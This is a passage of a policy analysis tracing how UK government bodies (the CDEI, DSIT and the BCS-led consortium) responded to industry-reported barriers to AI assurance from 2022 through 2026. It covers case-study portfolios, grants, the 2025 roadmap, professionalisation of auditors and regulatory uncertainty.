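| Barrier | Remedy the CDEI named | Status in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | E-learning module on AI assurance, made with the Alan Turing Institute | Available |
| Lack of knowledge or skills | Guidance on data-driven tools in recruitment | Available |
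| Lack of awareness of techniques | OECD database of tools for trustworthy AI | Forthcoming |
| Lack of awareness of standards | AI Standards Hub | Available |
| Lack of demand | The CDEI's AI Assurance Guide | Available |
| No way to recognise assurance efforts | The CDEI's report on self-driving vehicles | Available |
| Lack of signposted good practice | Portfolio of case studies | Forthcoming |
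| Regulatory uncertainty | White Paper on AI regulation | Forthcoming |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Government's work with regulators and others on the new framework | Under way |

### Remedies that already existed

Five of the remedies were already available when companies reported these barriers, so either the companies had not heard of them or the remedies were not enough. For instance, when recruiters asked for more guidance, the CDEI pointed them to guidance it had already published with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a trade body, on what to check before and during a purchase, before use, and afterwards. It said it would keep promoting this guidance and find out whether recruiters wanted more.

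Two of the CDEI's responses are poorly matched to the problems they were meant to address. The CDEI responded to lack of demand with its own guide, which outlines the benefits of assurance, but a managing director who has never heard of responsible AI is unlikely to read it. It listed its August 2022 proposals for regulating self-driving vehicles as a response to vehicle companies that wanted a kitemark. Those proposals advised officials preparing new legislation and did not create a recognised mark, though they might eventually lead to one.

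Another request was for a scheme to certify or accredit the firms that sell assurance. The table lists no action to meet it, and the CDEI wrote only that certification might be added to the toolbox in the longer term.

In 2024 DSIT was still recommending the older AI Standards Hub and its e-learning modules, but it gave no figures for how many companies had used them.

### The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques

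Only one later product, a portfolio of case studies, is explicitly linked to the findings. On the report's web page, the CDEI wrote that it would work with techUK on the portfolio "to address the desire for signposted guidance" that companies had expressed. Lack of signposted best practice was a high priority in both finance and CAV, and CAV participants had asked to see what good assurance looked like.

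The CDEI said submissions were "still open", so it had asked for case studies before it published the findings they were meant to address. This slightly weakens the link between the findings and the portfolio. The CDEI may have been acting on what it had already heard at the symposium and in interviews, or it may have planned the portfolio anyway.

The CDEI had promised the Portfolio for spring 2023 and launched it that June. In it, companies describe how they have used techniques such as impact assessments and performance tests. Participants had asked for something close to this, a collection of techniques with examples from different sectors, and the CDEI kept adding to the Portfolio after its launch. But the CDEI had invited companies to "showcase" their own work, and a company has little reason to submit an audit that went badly. An entry can show the recruitment agency that a kind of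 bias test exists and is in use, but it is much weaker evidence that the test works or that the firm offering it is any good.

### Guidance, grants and four promises

When a reader of the CDEI's blog later asked what practical support companies could expect, Nuala Polo replied for the CDEI that it was working with industry in the report's three sectors. She listed the recruitment guidance, the Portfolio and a new grant competition as "other ways" of supporting industry. She did not present the competition as a result of the report, although she had good reason to show that the report had led to action.

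DSIT ran the competition, called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, in 2024. It awarded over £500,000 to four teams developing new ways to audit AI systems for bias in healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. According to the UK government, the organisers encouraged the winners to consider what fairness means in society as well as the statistics, and to work with regulators. The challenge ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are publicly available. Two of the four sectors were also in the temperature check. However, the grants paid for new techniques, whereas companies in 2022 had mostly complained that they didn't know which existing ones to use.

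By 2024 the CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of DSIT. The new name dropped "ethics" and added "adoption", which suited a government that increasingly presented assurance as a way to get more companies using AI. That year the unit published an updated *Introduction to AI Assurance*, aimed especially at smaller firms, and in March it published guidance for companies that buy and use AI for recruitment. DSIT described the recruitment guidance as the first in a series and promised a guide for financial services "in the near future", but the actions in the 2025 roadmap do not include that guide.

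In November 2024, DSIT promised four further actions.

| Action | DSIT's promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Platform | A single website for assurance tools, services and guidance | No clear sign of a launch |
| Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance | Publication by the end of 2024 | Appeared on 3 September 2025 |
| Work with the AI Safety Institute | More money for the institute's grants, and an update by spring 2025 on other support for the market | New grants opened in March 2025, and an £11 million fund followed in September |
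| Terminology tool | Definitions of the terms used in the UK and abroad, developed with American and British measurement institutes | No clear sign of a launch |

The platform is the most relevant to the 2022 findings because DSIT designed it to increase demand. It was to include AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool based on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and an American risk framework. This was the closest the government came to meeting small firms' request for free tools. DSIT also hoped to build the tool into government procurement, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to use it. The 2025 roadmap mentions neither the platform nor the tool, but DSIT may not have dropped them, because it said it would continue with work outside the roadmap.

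The grants also fit awkwardly with the promise. DSIT announced that the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, would fund researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. That may produce better ways of testing AI, but it does little directly for a British company that sells bias audits.

### Why the 2025 roadmap started with individuals

In the 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to show that buyers can rely on an audit, and decided to begin with professional certification. If the recruitment agency paid for an outside bias audit, a professional certificate would show that the auditor is qualified. Certification of the audit process would show that the test follows a recognised method, and accreditation would show that the auditing firm is competent.

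Its main argument was that the market and the standards were too immature for the alternatives. Assurance firms often combine several methods to suit one customer, which would make it hard to certify a single process. A certificate would also cover a method only as it stood when certified, and a firm might hesitate to improve its test if that meant applying again. Accreditation would be difficult because the services on sale varied too widely to write general requirements easily for all assurance firms, and there were few standards to assess them against. The government thought that certifying firms' management systems might be the most feasible form of quality control for now.

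Professionalisation had a precedent in cyber security, where the UK Cyber Security Council has its own standard of competence. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had called for registration of AI assurance professionals.

But the argument that AI assurance is too immature also applies to certifying people. An examiner who wants to know whether a candidate can audit a hiring algorithm needs some agreement on how to audit one, and the government had put off the other options because that agreement was lacking. It partly accepted this point, saying that setting up a regulated professional body straight away might be premature and that the profession's boundaries would be hard to draw. It therefore decided only to prepare a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, and to leave certificates for later, which is more modest than "professionalisation" suggests. This plan is easier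 to defend, because people can agree that an auditor should disclose who is paying her even if they haven't yet agreed on how to measure fairness.

Companies in 2022 had instead asked for certification or accreditation of assurance *providers*. An auditor's qualification gives customers some help in choosing a provider, but the auditor's firm may still let the vendor choose what she examines. The government also left certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, so the roadmap did not cover the kind of mark that vehicle companies had wanted to show their customers.

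Accreditation has since moved faster than work on the profession. UKAS accredited its first certifier of AI management systems in November 2025, seven months before work on the profession formally began. That accreditation covers one narrow service, and the wider scheme is still only a proposal. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggested that the AI Security Institute should help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure. UKAS could then certify the firms that met them, and the resulting list would help both private customers and government buyers. The paper was published in November 2026, almost four years after the CDEI reported that companies wanted such a scheme.

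### The £11 million fund

The 2025 roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of dealing with the risks of highly capable AI, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. The government said private investors had little incentive to pay for such work, which makes the fund a reasonable use of public money, but this work is very different from helping a recruiter check its CV software. The ministerial statement of the same day, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), limited its focus to the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy.

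It is unclear whether any of the money has reached an applicant. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), given on 8 June, the then technology secretary cited the fund as evidence that the government was backing the industry, but gave no details of applications or awards. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, was last updated on 28 July. It marks the fund as active but still describes the money as something the fund "will issue", and lists no call for applications or winners. The entry is not very carefully compiled, since it gives the start year as 2023, two years before the fund was announced.

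Kendall's speech also included a measure closer to the 2022 requests, an expansion of BridgeAI to £100 million. The scheme matches British companies with British AI suppliers, and she said it would include support with skills and assurance. She did not say how much of the money would go to assurance.

### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

On the same day, the government launched the body that is supposed to prepare the new profession. DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, and BCS leads it. Its chair is the technologist Emma McGuigan, and its vice-chair is Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS. The other founding members are:

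- UKAS and the British Standards Institution
- the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute, a professional body for quality management
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society
- two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall

techUK runs an industry advisory group alongside them. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the consortium a research organisation concerned with the public interest, which the CDEI did not report consulting in 2022, but there is still no group that speaks directly for job applicants or borrowers.

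The consortium has an initial term of one year, until about June 2027. Its main tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills that different assurance jobs require, and work out what information auditors need from the companies they audit. The last task addresses a problem that the CDEI's list of 13 barriers left out. An auditor might need only a vendor's documents for one service and full access to the model for another. A vendor that knew in advance what each service required could refuse fewer requests, and would be less likely to hand over private data that the auditor didn't need.

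BCS has since divided the work into five streams, adding one on data standards and compatibility with other countries' rules and another on the profession's long-term future. It expects that practitioners will probably show they follow the code by joining a professional register. BCS sells memberships and had campaigned for registration before the government chose this route, so it may gain from a register. A register may still be a good idea, but BCS's interest in it is a reason for someone else to check whether customers find it useful.

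Nearly six months into the term, BCS's page for the consortium lists what each stream should deliver, but no finished work. Nothing is due until the end of the first year. Meanwhile, BCS continues to make the case for professional standards. In September its deputy president, Emma Logan, argued that they would give people confidence that AI is safe, according to *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026).

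### Regulation and the change of prime minister

The CDEI looked to the White Paper to address regulatory uncertainty. The government published it in March 2023 and kept the July 2022 plan to leave AI to existing regulators. After reading it, companies still did not know which audit would satisfy which regulator.

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and said it would place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2026 it had not brought in a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, wants countries to agree on common principles before Britain legislates further. He hopes to reach that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, and the government has given no timetable for a bill. In September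 a parliamentary human rights committee called for comprehensive AI legislation, and in November the government replied by stressing the role of existing regulators.

Ministers have meanwhile sought narrower powers. In October they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which leaves companies unsure where that might be.

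The uncertainty remains. Data protection and equality law apply to the recruitment agency much as they did in 2022, and no AI law specifies which bias audit it should buy. A company that postponed an audit in 2022 until the UK's rules became clear would still be waiting. According to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026), uncertainty about governance and assurance was a common barrier in the government's sector advisers' June 2026 plans for wider use of AI.

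The assurance programme seems to have survived the change of prime minister, although Burnham merged its department, DSIT, into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*. The government's website now files the 2025 roadmap under the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", but this label identifies who was in office and does not mean that the policy has ended. Kanishka Narayan, who launched the consortium, is still the AI minister and now attends cabinet. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still treated the roadmap and the fund as current policy. This suggests that the work continues, but it does not amount to a new funding commitment from the new government.

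### How much influence did the report have?

Later government documents give the temperature check little credit. The UK government's 2025 roadmap lists the research behind its decisions: an economic analysis, several expert roundtables, a roundtable on auditors' skills, and a study of the EU's AI Act. The list omits the 2022 report. It covers only DSIT's own research and may be incomplete, but the omission is still striking because the roadmap is about the quality of assurance firms, an issue participants had raised with the CDEI.

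In 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, introduced DSIT's market report as the first to survey the state of the UK's AI assurance market. His wording could seem to overlook the CDEI's survey. The report's executive summary describes only the economic analysis as new, which is fair because the CDEI had not tried to measure the market's size.

DSIT probably reused one part of the earlier report in its 2024 research, the choice of sectors. Its interviews covered recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles, the same unusual combination that the CDEI had chosen. The same unit was responsible for both projects, though it did not say that it had carried the choice over.

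techUK provides more continuity than the documents do. It co-hosted the 2022 symposium, helped with the Portfolio and now leads the consortium's advisory group. In an article on the consortium's launch, techUK traced its role back to the Portfolio and said that the consortium was "not a starting point for industry". People who took part in these projects could have passed on what companies said in 2022 without anyone citing the report.

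The government's priorities also moved away from the report's. Lack of demand had the second-highest ratings in 2022, and in 2024 DSIT planned the assurance platform to address it. The 2025 roadmap lists four problems, all with the supply of assurance: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. Better auditors may eventually attract more customers, but none of the roadmap's actions gives the recruitment agency a direct reason to hire one.

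The Portfolio is therefore the only product that can be credited to the report with much confidence, although the call for case studies came before the report. The skills work is harder to attribute. It addresses the report's best-supported finding, but the CDEI had already called for routes into an assurance profession in its 2021 roadmap, so the government might well have done the same work without the survey.
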